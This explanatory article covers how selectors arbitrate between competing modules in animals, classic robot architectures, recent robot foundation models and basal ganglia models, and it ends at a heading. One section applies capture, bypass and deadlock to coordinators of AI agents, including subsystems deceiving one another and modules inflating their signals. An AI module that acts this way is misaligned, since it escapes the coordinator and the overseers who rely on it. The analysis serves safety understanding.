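# How arbitration between competing subsystems fails in modular AI agents

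## What is arbitration, and what counts as its failure?

Arbitration is the process that decides which subsystem controls an agent's actions when the agent has several subsystems with different tasks. The agent may be an animal, a mobile robot, or a program in which one language model assigns tasks to others. The subsystems run in parallel and share a resource that cannot serve them all at once, such as legs, wheels or a company's payment account. A *module* is a subsystem that can propose or carry out actions in pursuit of its own task. A *selector* is the component that decides which module, or which mix of modules, controls the shared resource. Researchers also call it an arbiter, switch or gate.

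Researchers in animal behaviour studied this problem as "behaviour switching" well before roboticists took it up as "action selection". Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, combined the two lines of work and proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, serve as a selector. Their account of the selection problem does not depend on this proposal being correct.

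### One body, three behaviours

Redgrave and colleagues start from an imaginary animal that can feed, drink or flee, but only one at a time. Each behaviour has a *salience*, a single number for how strongly the animal's current circumstances support it. These circumstances can be external, such as food in view, or internal, such as low energy reserves.

Suppose an animal's saliences, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.60 for feeding, 0.35 for drinking and 0.05 for fleeing. A selector that picks the largest number lets the animal eat. If a hawk's shadow then raises fleeing to 0.90, the same rule makes the animal run. Both choices are correct, even though the selector has no information about hawks. In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024) make the general point that a selector of this kind needs to receive only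 how salient an option is, not what the option is. They add that brains may also have ways of selecting that don't use salience.

Comparing 0.90 with 0.60 makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale, a *common currency*, which somebody or something has to create. In *A Robot Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006) built a small wheeled robot that gathers cylinders as a stand-in for food. The salience of each of its five modules is a weighted sum of sensory signals (a wall nearby, an object in the gripper) and two drives loosely modelled on hunger and fear. The researchers created the robot's common currency themselves by tuning the weights by hand.

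Researchers disagree about whether brains have a single currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review, questions the idea but cites supporting work in which activity in one part of the frontal cortex tracked the rate at which people traded money for the sight of attractive faces. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making and intersystem competition*, defends the idea against critics who argue that dissimilar psychological systems share no currency and that some routes to action bypass value altogether. Both objections also apply to machines, which are not guaranteed a common scale unless a designer or a training process supplies one.

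In the next example, there is no hawk, and drinking is almost as salient as feeding. Each minute of eating lowers the salience of feeding by 0.04, and each minute of drinking lowers the salience of drinking by the same amount. Food and water are two minutes' walk apart, and walking changes neither salience. The table shows the first six minutes of eating or drinking under two rules. Under the plain rule, the behaviour with the larger salience always wins. Under the other, a rival behaviour takes over only if its salience exceeds that of the current behaviour by more than 0.12.

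| Minute | Plain rule: feed / drink | Choice | With margin: feed / drink | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 / 0.58 | feed | 0.60 / 0.58 | feed |
| 2 | 0.56 / 0.58 | drink | 0.56 / 0.58 | feed |
| 3 | 0.56 / 0.54 | feed | 0.52 / 0.58 | feed |
| 4 | 0.52 / 0.54 | drink | 0.48 / 0.58 | feed |
| 5 | 0.52 / 0.50 | feed | 0.44 / 0.58 | drink |
| 6 | 0.48 / 0.50 | drink | 0.44 / 0.54 | drink |

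Under the plain rule, the animal switches between eating and drinking every minute. To eat and drink for a total of eleven minutes, it makes ten walks, which take another twenty minutes. This rapid switching between closely matched modules, which keeps either from finishing its task, is called *dithering*. With the margin, the animal eats for four minutes, walks once, and then drinks for seven. The margin is a form of *hysteresis*, a bias towards the module already in control. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that a circuit can produce the same effect with a feedback loop that boosts support for that module.

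The larger the hysteresis margin, the more likely it is to block a necessary switch. With a margin of 0.12, the hawk's 0.90 easily exceeds the 0.72 needed to interrupt feeding at 0.60. With a margin of 0.35, it would need to exceed 0.95, and the animal would go on eating.

Real animals do persist with a goal, though a fixed margin describes how they do so only roughly at best. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave 15 hungry and thirsty mice hundreds of choices per session between two equally reachable spouts, one for liquid food and one for water. The mice chose the same spout in long runs, then switched suddenly. When the two needs were roughly in balance, they repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better than the needs did. The switches fit a random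 process in which relative need shifts the odds, rather than a fixed threshold, so noise seems to be part of how a mouse switches goals.

### What a good selector does

The 2024 article by Prescott and colleagues reduces the requirements to four. All else being equal, the selector should prefer the module with the highest salience. It should switch cleanly, so that even a slight advantage leads to a quick and complete decision. It should prevent *distortion*, in which losing modules interfere with the winner's performance, as when an animal running from a hawk keeps veering towards its food. Finally, it should let a winning module keep control at a lower salience than it needed to gain control, so that the module can finish.

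The cylinder-gathering robot shows why the last of these matters. To pick up a cylinder, it has to back away and lower its gripper, and while it backs away its sensors generally cannot detect the cylinder. A salience based on sensing alone would therefore drop sharply halfway through the pick-up. To prevent this, Prescott and colleagues gave the pick-up module a "busy signal", with which it raises its own salience until the gripper arm is upright again. This sensible fix also means that the module helps set the number the selector uses to evaluate it.

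The four requirements partly conflict, since a slightly higher salience should decide an open contest but should not interrupt a module in the middle of its task. A more important limitation is that all four take the saliences as given. A selector could satisfy every requirement and still choose badly for the agent if the saliences are wrong.

### Central and distributed selection

Arbitration can happen without a separate selector. The simplest scheme that *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors* (Jiang and Pan, 2022) describes is the "race model", in which each module accumulates evidence independently and acts when it reaches its own threshold. Nothing in this scheme prevents two modules from reaching their thresholds at the same time, or a later decision from overwriting an earlier one.

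Mutual inhibition selects a module by having each one send a suppressing signal to every other. A module with a small lead suppresses its rivals slightly more than they suppress it. This weakens their suppression of it, so the gap widens until only one module remains active. No single component makes the selection. The alternative is a central selector, which receives a salience from each module and sends back a signal that enables or blocks that module.

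Mutual inhibition needs far more connections than a central selector as the number of modules grows. With n modules, mutual inhibition needs a connection from each module to every other, or n(n − 1) in all. A central selector needs one connection to and one from each module, or 2n. Redgrave and colleagues credit this comparison to Snaith and Holland (1990), in *An investigation of two mediation strategies suitable for behavioural control*. For the animal with three behaviours, both designs need six connections. With ten modules, mutual inhibition needs 90 and a central selector needs 20. An eleventh module adds another 20 connections under mutual inhibition and two under a central selector.

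In *Modelling Natural Intelligence*, Prescott argues that this cost may have forced vertebrates to evolve central selectors as their brains grew. Jellyfish, by contrast, largely manage without specialised selection mechanisms.

The other argument for a central selector is that engineers, or evolution, can change it separately from the modules. When selection emerges from the whole network, improving one module's steering may change which module is selected. A central selector also gives anyone inspecting or testing the system one place to look.

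Brains do not fit this contrast neatly. Richman and colleagues found that about a fifth of the neurons they recorded, spread over many regions, carried information about a mouse's next choice before the trial began. Redgrave and colleagues themselves expect selection to occur throughout the brain, with a central device resolving conflicts between widely separated systems.

They also point out that an animal has many resources to allocate. Most people can walk and chew gum at the same time, so the legs and the jaw can have separate selectors. But separate selectors can produce combinations that are physically possible but unwise, such as walking forwards while looking backwards. Preventing these combinations requires at least one more level of selection above those selectors.

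In the central design of Redgrave and colleagues, each module sends commands to the muscles over its own direct line rather than through the selector. The selector only blocks or unblocks these lines, so it cannot stop commands on any line it is unable to block.

### Where learned saliences come from

Modules that learn often get their numbers from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent uses a numerical *reward* to improve its behaviour. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return from a given moment as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1.0 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The *Q-value* of an action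 in a given state is a module's estimate of the return if the agent takes that action and then carries on as the module predicts. Q-values can serve as saliences, but they do not automatically form a common currency, because modules can use different discount factors. In a module with γ = 0.9, the same reward 15 steps away counts as only 0.21.

### Capture, bypass and deadlock

*Capture* is a failure in which the selector works as built, but one module's signals determine its choices against the agent's overall goal. For example, if an office printer prints urgent jobs first and one department's software marks every job as urgent by default, the printer will follow its rule and print that department's jobs first all day. The same thing would happen to the animal if its feeding module used a scale from 0 to 10 while the others used 0 to 1. Moderate hunger would score 6.0 and always beat the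 hawk's 0.90.

*Bypass* is a failure in which a module affects the world by a route that the selector does not control. A thermostat may control a house's boiler correctly, but the bedroom can still overheat if a plug-in heater there runs on its own timer. Adjusting the thermostat does not help, because the heater is not connected to it.

In *deadlock*, no module has effective control. For example, if four cars reach a crossroads together and each driver has to give way to the car on the right, nobody moves. The definition also covers an agent that stays where it is although every module would gain from moving, for example because each module vetoes the move another prefers. Richman and colleagues trace the problem to Aristotle, who asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would remain stuck between food and drink. In dithering, a related failure, each module gets control but loses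 it too soon to use it.

A selector can also weight its inputs badly, which is a different fault. Suppose an animal's modules send accurate saliences of 0.90 for fleeing and 0.60 for feeding, but the selector halves every fleeing salience because its designer thought hawks were rare. It compares 0.45 with 0.60, and the animal goes on eating. No module has taken over the decision, every action still passes through the selector, and the feeding module is firmly in control. The designer can fix this fault by correcting the weight given to fleeing.

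The line between bad judgement and capture is somewhat blurred, because any selector that a large signal can overwhelm could also be called badly designed. A useful test is to change the module and leave the selector alone. Under capture, the agent's choices follow the module's signal and get worse as that signal grows. The selector that halves alarms shows bad judgement instead, because it makes its mistake even when every signal is accurate.

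A default setting, a timer and a traffic rule were enough to produce these failures, so they do not require modules with intentions. More capable modules could also deceive one another. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track its own success. The second may deceive the first if it becomes much more capable. The survey notes that treating such subsystems as separate agents with goals is not particularly realistic. But a training process that strengthens whichever module gains control can produce inflated signals even if the module contains nothing resembling a plan.

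Many designs include a *coordinator*, a selector that also assigns tasks to modules and reads their reports. Examining the coordinator is easier than examining every component, but a safe coordinator does not guarantee a safe agent, and each failure shows a different reason why. A captured coordinator may have unobjectionable goals and follow its rules while a module's reports determine what it decides. If a module can bypass the coordinator, the agent can do things the coordinator never decided on. A deadlocked coordinator cannot give control to the module that would slow or stop the agent.

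Evidence about the coordinator is the weakest guide to an agent's safety when the modules are themselves capable agents. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that an entity can set its subsystems' goals as it pleases unless sub-entities with some autonomy run those subsystems. *Embedded Agency* advises against relying on an agent to outsmart its intelligent parts without a strong account of why it always could. Evidence about the coordinator alone, however good, therefore does not settle whether the agent is safe until someone has ruled out capture, bypass and deadlock for its particular modules and connections.

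## How do robots decide which behaviour gets control?

Roboticists have built selectors since the mid-1980s, and anyone who can read a robot's wiring or code can work out what information its selector receives and what the selector can block. Whether a selector can be captured or bypassed depends mostly on where its information comes from, whether it can check that information, and whether any module has its own path to the motors.

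An invented example shows how much the designs differ. A small vehicle is driving near the right-hand edge of a road, with a ditch beyond it. A wide crate stands ahead, slightly left of the vehicle's path, and the goal is straight ahead behind the crate. The vehicle has one module each for avoiding obstacles, staying on the road and reaching the goal. It can steer hard left, soft left, straight, soft right or hard right. Going straight or soft left would hit the crate, and either right turn would end in the ditch, so the vehicle should go hard left.

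### Fixed priorities

The simplest selector ranks the modules and uses the command from the highest-ranked module that issues one. Suppose the obstacle module's first choice is hard right, which takes the vehicle furthest from the crate. The road module's first choice is soft left, and the goal module's is straight. If the obstacle module ranks first, the vehicle drives into the ditch. If either of the others ranks first, the vehicle hits the crate. No ranking can produce hard left, because it is no module's first choice.

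The best-known controller built on fixed priorities is the *subsumption architecture*, which Brooks (1986) introduced in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. In Brooks's controller, the bottom layer keeps the robot from touching things, the next makes it wander, and the third picks a distant spot and heads for it. Each layer consists of a few simple programs that send messages along fixed wires. A higher layer takes over by *suppression*. Its wire ends at the input of a lower-layer program, and a message on that wire replaces the usual input and blocks it for a set time. The lower layer keeps running while this happens. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the lower layer's messages get through again once that time has passed.

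The layer that avoids collisions is at the bottom, where the others can override it, so Brooks protected against collisions in two ways. The wandering layer overrides the bottom layer's evasive steering, but it also takes over the job of avoiding obstacles. It treats each obstacle as a repulsive force, adds up the forces and adjusts the desired heading accordingly. The bottom layer also has a collision detector with a halt line that runs directly to the program that drives the robot forward, and no higher layer suppresses that line. This bypass would be dangerous if it could carry any command, but it can only stop the robot.

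The robot hit nothing in several hours of running, although Brooks adds that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". The design has no check on what the messages contain. O'Reilly (2005) points out in *Control Arbitration*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that a suppression node passes on a higher-priority message without examining its content. A faulty higher layer therefore keeps control for as long as it keeps sending.

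Critics objected more to the fixed order than to the missing check. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, quotes two engineers who had tried subsumption and found that small changes to a low layer forced them to redesign the whole controller, and that a low layer should sometimes override a high one. Gat regards Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans, as the probable limit of the approach, and found no record of it ever completing its task flawlessly. Kaminka, in *Behavior Selection*, warns more generally that ordered lists of rules become very hard to get right as a system grows.

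O'Reilly's slides also include the opposite view, from the robot programmer Joseph Jones, that a fixed ranking can almost always be made to work given a well-reasoned decomposition of the problem. Priorities that change while the robot runs are harder to predict and debug. The two views are compatible because Jones's claim depends mostly on the decomposition being well reasoned. In the scene, that would mean giving one module responsibility for both the crate and the ditch. That module could choose hard left, but then the module, not the selector, would weigh one danger against the other.

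Behaviour trees, which came to robotics from video games, are a tidier way to write down fixed priorities. The program works through the tree from its root many times a second. Each leaf tests a condition or carries out an action, then returns "success", "failure" or "running". A *sequence* node goes through its branches in order and stops at the first that fails or is still running. A *fallback* node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running. The vehicle's tree might be a fallback node with two branches. The first is a sequence that tests whether a crate is near and, if so, steers away from it. The second drives to the goal. Because the program normally repeats the crate test on every pass, a new crate can interrupt the drive.

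The tree's choices depend on what its leaves return, so it cannot distinguish an action that is making progress from one that returns "running" forever unless the designer adds a time limit or an independent test. With one branch per module, it would drive the vehicle into the ditch or the crate just as a plain ranking does.

### Votes

Julio Rosenblatt's Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN), which steered Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles in the 1990s, lets modules share control by voting. Each module gives every steering option a vote between −1 and +1. The selector multiplies each vote by the module's weight, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. It also smooths the totals so that the vehicle can steer between two options. The weights, which add up to 1, come from the user or from a separate program that changes them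 during a mission.

Here are possible votes for the scene:

| Module (weight) | Hard left | Soft left | Straight | Soft right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles (0.5) | +0.8 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Stay on road (0.3) | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Reach goal (0.2) | −0.4 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Weighted total | +0.50 | +0.10 | −0.21 | +0.02 | +0.12 |

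Hard left wins easily. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, calls such an option a compromise candidate, meaning one that is not the best for any single task but is the best when all the tasks are considered together. Voting can find it because each module rates all five options, whereas a ranking uses only the top module's favourite.

The result still depends on the weights, though perhaps less than one might expect. DAMN vehicles reached their goals while avoiding obstacles with weights of 0.75 for obstacle avoidance and 0.25 for goal seeking, and also with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The weights matter more in the scene because it has two dangers. If avoiding obstacles has a weight of 0.9 and each of the other behaviours has 0.05, hard right scores 0.83 and hard left scores 0.73, so the vehicle ends up in the ditch again.

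DAMN's selector can keep votes within range but has no independent way to check their accuracy. If the goal module wrongly gives −1 to hard left and +1 to hard right, the totals become 0.38 for hard left and 0.40 for hard right, and the vehicle turns into the ditch even though every vote is within range. Limits on votes and weights still restrict what a faulty module can do. The goal module could not make the vehicle drive straight into the crate, whatever it voted, because its weight is too small.

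Votes can also be out of date. Some DAMN modules vote ten times a second and others once every ten seconds, and the selector adds up the latest vote from each. A route planner's vote may therefore be based on where the vehicle was ten seconds ago.

DAMN uses a different rule for speed. Each speed module outputs the highest speed that meets its own constraint, and the selector takes the lowest of these values, so no module can make the vehicle go faster than the others allow. But one faulty module that always outputs zero can keep the vehicle stopped.

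### Adding forces

In *Planning to Behave*, Arkin and MacKenzie describe a robot controlled by *motor schemas*, modules that each produce a force. One schema pulls the robot towards the goal with constant strength, and another pushes it away from nearby obstacles. The robot adds up the forces and moves accordingly.

We can write each force in the scene as a pair of numbers, the push to the right followed by the push forwards. The goal contributes (0, 1.0), the crate (0.1, −0.7) and the ditch (−0.2, 0). They add up to (−0.1, 0.3), which points about 18 degrees left of straight ahead and is about a third as strong as the goal's pull alone. The vehicle therefore moves slowly soft left, towards the crate.

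Voting did better because the obstacle module could rate both hard turns highly and the options between them badly. A force has only one direction, so it cannot represent "left or right, but not the middle". Adding forces combines their directions, and the result may be unacceptable even when each direction is acceptable on its own. This describes only one moment, and as the vehicle approaches, the crate's push grows and may still turn it aside, or the forces may cancel and leave it stuck.

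Adding forces takes very little computation, produces smooth movement, and needs no list of options. But every active schema affects every movement, which is normal in this design but counts as distortion in others.

### Spreading activation

In *How to Do the Right Thing*, Maes (1989) proposed a network in which the choice of behaviour emerges from modules exciting and inhibiting one another. Each module has lists of the conditions it needs to run, those it is likely to make true, and those it is likely to make false. For example, "drink" needs water within reach, and "approach water" brings water within reach.

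In Tyrrell's description of the procedure, each module has an activation level. Conditions that are true raise the activation of the modules that need them, and goals such as relieving thirst raise the activation of modules that would achieve them. Modules then pass activation to each other. If there is no water within reach, "drink" cannot run, so it passes activation to "approach water", which would supply the missing condition. A module also lowers the activation of any other that would undo a condition it needs. Among the modules whose conditions all hold and whose activation is above a threshold, the program runs the one with the highest activation, then resets that module's activation to zero. If no module qualifies, the program lowers the threshold by 10% and repeats the cycle.

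Lowering the threshold protects against one form of deadlock, in which at least one module could run but none has enough support to reach the threshold. The designer can also adjust several settings that, as Maes explains in *Adaptive Action Selection*, trade off pursuing goals against responding to the surroundings, speed against quality, and persistence against adaptability. The weak point is that a module's list of effects may be wrong. If the list includes finding water, thirst will activate the module even if it never finds any.

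The table answers the three questions for each design.

| Design | Who supplies the information? | Can the selector check it? | Do modules have their own path to the motors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | Modules send messages; the designer fixes the priorities | No, it ignores their content | In Brooks's robot, the collision detector has a halt line |
| Behaviour tree | Leaves return results; the designer fixes the order | Only through tests the designer adds | Often: a running action may command the motors directly |
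| DAMN | Modules vote; the user or a program sets the weights | Only that votes are within range | No, commands go through the selector |
| Motor schemas | Each module supplies a force | No, it adds the forces | No, but every active module affects the movement |
| Spreading activation | Sensors, goals and the designer's lists | No, it takes the lists as correct | No, only the chosen module runs |

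In all five designs, the selector depends on information it cannot verify by itself. The designs differ more in how much one piece of bad information can change the result. A single message can determine the whole result under subsumption, whereas a single DAMN module can shift it only as far as the module's weight allows.

### Tyrrell's comparison

Tyrrell compared selection mechanisms by having each control the same simulated animal. The animal has unreliable senses and has to find food and water, avoid predators and other hazards, keep clean, sleep in its den and mate. Tyrrell scored each run by the number of times the animal mated in its lifetime, and ran each mechanism 6,600 times, spread over four versions of the simulated world.

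| Mechanism | How it selects | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton network | Preferences from all needs count until the final choice of action | 8.31 |
| Drives | The strongest need takes control | 6.23 |
| Decision hierarchy | One option wins at each level, from general need down to action | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's model | Urges build up like water in a reservoir | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | Spreading activation | 0.25 |

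The winner was Tyrrell's own extension of a robot controller by Rosenblatt and David Payton, a forerunner of DAMN. The most informative comparison is with the decision hierarchy, which used much of the same network but discarded the losing options at every level and scored about a quarter lower. Tyrrell took this as evidence that a selector should keep considering every need's preferences until it picks an action.

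Combining preferences is not enough, however. Tyrrell's first version of the winning network added them up, and it scored zero. One reason was double counting. A hungry animal might have one preference for approaching food it can see, another for approaching food it remembers and a third for exploring. If all three favour going west, a plain sum counts the same hunger three times. The final version relied mainly on the strongest preference for each action and the strongest against it. It also gave less weight to actions with distant or uncertain benefits. DAMN's weighted sum can also double count when two modules respond to the same fact.

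Maes's network did badly partly because its sensors registered only whether a condition was true, so it could not distinguish a faint sign of food from a strong one. Resetting the winning behaviour's activation to zero also made it hard for the animal to persist with anything. Tyrrell (1994) later argued that central features of the design were to blame. In 1993, though, he had conceded that Maes's precise specification left less room to interpret the network favourably. He had also cautioned that small differences between scores meant little. He left out subsumption because he considered it a way of building selectors that doesn't specify how to choose.

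In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson used Tyrrell's own simulator to challenge his main conclusion. Bryson's controller, Edmund, goes down a list of priorities such as fleeing, mating and returning home, then follows only the branch it has chosen, much as a behaviour tree does. It beat Tyrrell's winning controller in three of the four worlds, by 9.12 to 8.09 in the standard one, and lost in the fourth by 11.23 to 13.38. The average scores over all four worlds were 8.51 and 8.31, which was not a statistically significant difference. When Bryson made food scarcer, Edmund's lead in the standard world grew to 8.17 against 4.77. Edmund was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds compared with the 264 weights in Tyrrell's network.

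This result undermines the claim that a selector needs input from every module to do well. But it doesn't show that priorities are better, because Bryson tuned Edmund carefully to the simulator. A search over 4,400 trials for good values of six thresholds raised the score by about 25%, and Bryson read the simulator's code to find out why Edmund was losing in the fourth world. In both studies, the winning controller belonged to the person running the comparison. The scores probably reflect the effort and skill behind each controller as well as its selection rule. For example, Bryson's first attempt, an animal that did nothing except pursue mates, lived less than half a day on average but still scored just over 2.0, eight times as much as Maes's network.

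Edmund also still used compromise, but inside a module, as in Brooks's wandering layer. When the animal kept running into cliffs and other creatures while chasing mates, Bryson changed the module that chose its direction to take these obstacles into account. A ranking can work well if the designer has already settled the hardest conflicts inside the modules, but testing only the selector will then miss possible failures in how the modules handle those conflicts.

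### Slow planners and fast controllers

Planning takes time, and a moving robot often cannot wait. Gat writes that when early robots made a plan and carried it out without checking, researchers had to run after them to press the emergency stop. By the early 1990s, several groups had independently settled on a design with three layers. A fast controller reacts to the sensors, a slow planner looks ahead, and a sequencer between them chooses which behaviour the controller runs.

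Gat's robot Alfred, which competed in a 1993 contest, shows how such a design can settle conflicts. A safety routine ran constantly in the fast layer, backing the robot away after a collision, stopping it when an obstacle was very close and slowing it when one was further off. If an obstacle was directly ahead, the fast layer had no basis for choosing between left and right, so the sequencer made that choice. Gat also wanted controllers to detect their own failures so that the slower layers could step in. Arkin and MacKenzie's robot worked similarly. A planner chose and configured the motor schemas, let them run, and made a new plan if they failed to reach the goal.

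Robot control systems introduced in 2025 again split control between a slow part and a fast part, this time using neural networks for both. The humanoid robot company Figure announced Helix in February. Its slow part is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which turns camera images and a request in ordinary language into a list of numbers seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network uses that list and its own camera images to issue movement commands 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, released a month later, pairs a vision-language model that runs about 10 times a second with an action network that runs about 120 times a second.

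In both designs, the fast network issues the movement commands and the slow model can only influence that network. No separate selector chooses between them. Helix's fast network issues more than 20 commands before the slow model can send an update. If a hand suddenly appears between the robot and the cup it is reaching for, the slow model's latest numbers may still favour reaching while the fast network's cameras show the hand. The robot's response then depends on how the fast network was trained to weigh the two. In effect, the fast network does the arbitration, and engineers have no list of priorities or table of weights to inspect.

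Helix 02, which Figure introduced in January 2026, added a third network below the other two. It runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact. The network above it sets targets for the joints, and the new network turns them into movement while keeping the robot upright. The lowest network therefore determines how closely the robot follows a target that would tip it over.

In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, a reasoning model plans the task and acts as a coordinator, giving the action model each step in ordinary language. If a step goes wrong, the reasoning model can give a different instruction, much as Gat's sequencer could switch to a different behaviour. This separation of planning from action is easier to follow than Helix's because an engineer can record an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and compare it with what the arm did. Helix's list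 of numbers can't be compared with the movement as directly, so finding out which model controlled the robot in a conflict means experimenting on the networks or inferring it from the robot's movements.

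## How does the brain select actions, and when does its selector break down?

Neuroscientists have to infer an animal's priorities from anatomy, injuries, drugs and models because they can't look them up in a program. Their best-known candidate for a selector is the basal ganglia, which every vertebrate has. Disorders of the basal ganglia can make it hard to start moving, as in Parkinson's disease, or cause unintended movements, as in Huntington's disease. Humphries and Gurney, in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, recall that by the late 1990s many researchers thought the basal ganglia helped to select movements but did not initiate them. This would explain why stimulating the basal ganglia can trigger a movement at once, while damaging them does not stop an animal from moving.

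Redgrave and colleagues based their proposal of a central selector partly on how the basal ganglia connect to the rest of the brain. The basal ganglia receive inputs from almost the whole cortex, from regions involved in emotion, and from the brainstem. Many of these inputs are thin side branches of fibres that carry commands to the motor system, so the basal ganglia may receive copies of those commands. They send outputs to brainstem areas that drive movement and to the thalamus, which relays signals back to the cortex. Rats without a cortex can still eat, groom, mate and defend themselves in basic ways, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours.

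### Selection by releasing a brake

The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly, about 60 times a second in primates, and inhibit the neurons they connect to. In the selector hypothesis, this inhibition holds back every action. To select one, the basal ganglia reduce the inhibition on it, which neuroscientists call *disinhibition*, and keep or increase the inhibition on the others.

Redgrave and colleagues describe experiments that disabled the brake in rats. Some researchers injected muscimol, which silences neurons, into the substantia nigra, where some of the output neurons are. Others injected picrotoxin, which blocks inhibition, into the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the head and eyes. Both treatments free the colliculus from the brake. The rats then seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers, and they bit it if they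 could. Unlike normal rats, they did not get used to repeated touches. Monkeys given similar treatments made compulsive eye movements.

The rats could still coordinate head and mouth well enough to bite a moving object. The orienting module therefore worked normally, but the rats had lost the ability to hold it back. The selector itself had stopped working and the module's commands took their usual route, so this failure was neither capture nor bypass.

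The brain's inhibition of actions also seems fairly specific. In 2024, Prescott and colleagues cited an experiment on neurons in the substantia nigra that fire in rhythm with a rat's licking. Activating these neurons with light stopped the licking but not blinking or whisker movements, although the colliculus helps control all three.

These experiments show that basal ganglia output can hold back an action, but not that the basal ganglia decide which action to release. Another part of the brain could make that choice and carry it out by changing basal ganglia output.

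### The Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave model

Two pathways run from the striatum, the main input structure, to the output neurons. In the *direct pathway*, neurons in the striatum inhibit the output neurons, which releases the brake. In the *indirect pathway*, they inhibit the globus pallidus, which normally inhibits the subthalamic nucleus. The subthalamic nucleus then excites the output neurons more strongly, which strengthens the brake.

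Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave's *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* (2001) divides the same wiring differently, into a *selection pathway*, which combines the direct pathway with the subthalamic nucleus, and a *control pathway*, which adjusts how the selection pathway works. In the model, each module's salience feeds into its own channel. The striatum inhibits only that channel's output, while the subthalamic nucleus excites the outputs of all the channels. A module with high salience therefore reduces the inhibition on itself and increases the inhibition on the other modules.

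In a simplified version with two modules and invented numbers, the output y of each channel is 0.2, plus 0.3 times the sum of both saliences, minus the module's own salience. Negative results count as 0. When both saliences are 0, the output is 0.2, which we can call y_c.

In the 2006 robot study, Prescott and colleagues turned each output into a gating signal, e = 1 − y/y_c, and limited it to the range from 0 to 1. They multiplied each module's motor commands by its gating signal and added up the results. A module with e = 1 has full control, one with e = 0.5 has its commands halved, and one with e = 0 has no effect. They counted a module as fully selected if e was at least 0.95 and as unselected if it was below 0.05. This gives five possible outcomes:

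| Saliences | Outputs y | Gating signals e | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.20 | 0 and 0.24 | 1 and 0 | Clean selection: one module fully selected, the rest unselected |
| 0.20 and 0 | 0.06 and 0.26 | 0.70 and 0 | Partial selection: at least one partly selected, none fully |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0 and 0.10 | 1 and 0.50 | Distorted selection: one fully selected, at least one other partly |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Multiple selection: two or more fully selected |
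| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.02 and 0.02 | No selection: all unselected |

The loser's gating signal depends on the saliences themselves as well as the winner's lead. If we add 0.4 to both saliences in the top row, they become 1.00 and 0.60. The lead is still 0.40, but the gating signals are now 1 and 0.60, so the losing module interferes with the winner. A selector that picked the largest number would treat both cases the same way.

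The full model has three features that this version leaves out. Neurons in the striatum have a threshold, so weak saliences don't activate them. The subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus form a loop that limits the broad excitation. Without that loop, each extra competitor would tighten all the brakes until no module could release its own. Humphries and Gurney added the third feature, a feedback loop through the thalamus, in 2002. When a module releases its brake, this loop increases the input to the module's channel, which produces hysteresis.

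Humphries and Gurney write that anatomists have since found at least two distinct groups of neurons in the globus pallidus, which the original model treats as a single group, and have traced a well-studied pathway from there back to the striatum. Later versions of the model include both. Humphries and Gurney judge the model by whether it has been useful, since they knew from the start that it was flawed. The robot experiments test only whether a circuit wired roughly like this can select actions at all.

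### How well the model selects

Prescott and colleagues first tested the model without a robot. They fixed one module's salience, raised a second module's from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and repeated this for 100 values of the first. Selection was clean in 78.6% of the 10,000 competitions and partial in 16.7%. The model selected neither module in 4.3% and produced a distorted result in 0.3%, but it never fully selected both. Clean selection broke down mainly when both saliences were above about 0.6 and closely matched.

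Next, they connected the model to the cylinder-gathering robot and ran five trials of 300 seconds. The robot usually began by following the walls. As its simulated fear fell and hunger rose, it looked for cylinders and carried them to a lit corner that served as a nest. Selection was clean in 84.4% of time steps, partial in 9.7% and absent in 5.9%, with no distorted or multiple selection. In about a tenth of time steps, hysteresis kept a module in control even though a rival had higher salience.

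These percentages measure how cleanly the selector gave control to a module, not whether it chose the right one. The robot delivered about three cylinders per trial, which is better evidence that the selector chose well. Selecting nothing was also appropriate at some time steps, when the robot had little fear or hunger and no reason to move. But the researchers had tuned the saliences by hand while watching the robot, so its success reflects their tuning as well as the circuit.

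In the last experiment, they added 0.4 to every module's salience at every time step and ran five trials of 120 seconds. The robot delivered no cylinders. The winner's average lead over its closest rival was slightly larger than before (0.173 compared with 0.154), which suggests that the problem was the high overall level of salience rather than closer competition. As hunger rose while the robot was following a wall, it slowed down and looked hesitant. When it found a cylinder, it repeatedly backed up as if to grasp it, then drove forward again with its gripper still raised and pushed the cylinder along the floor.

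### How the robot got trapped

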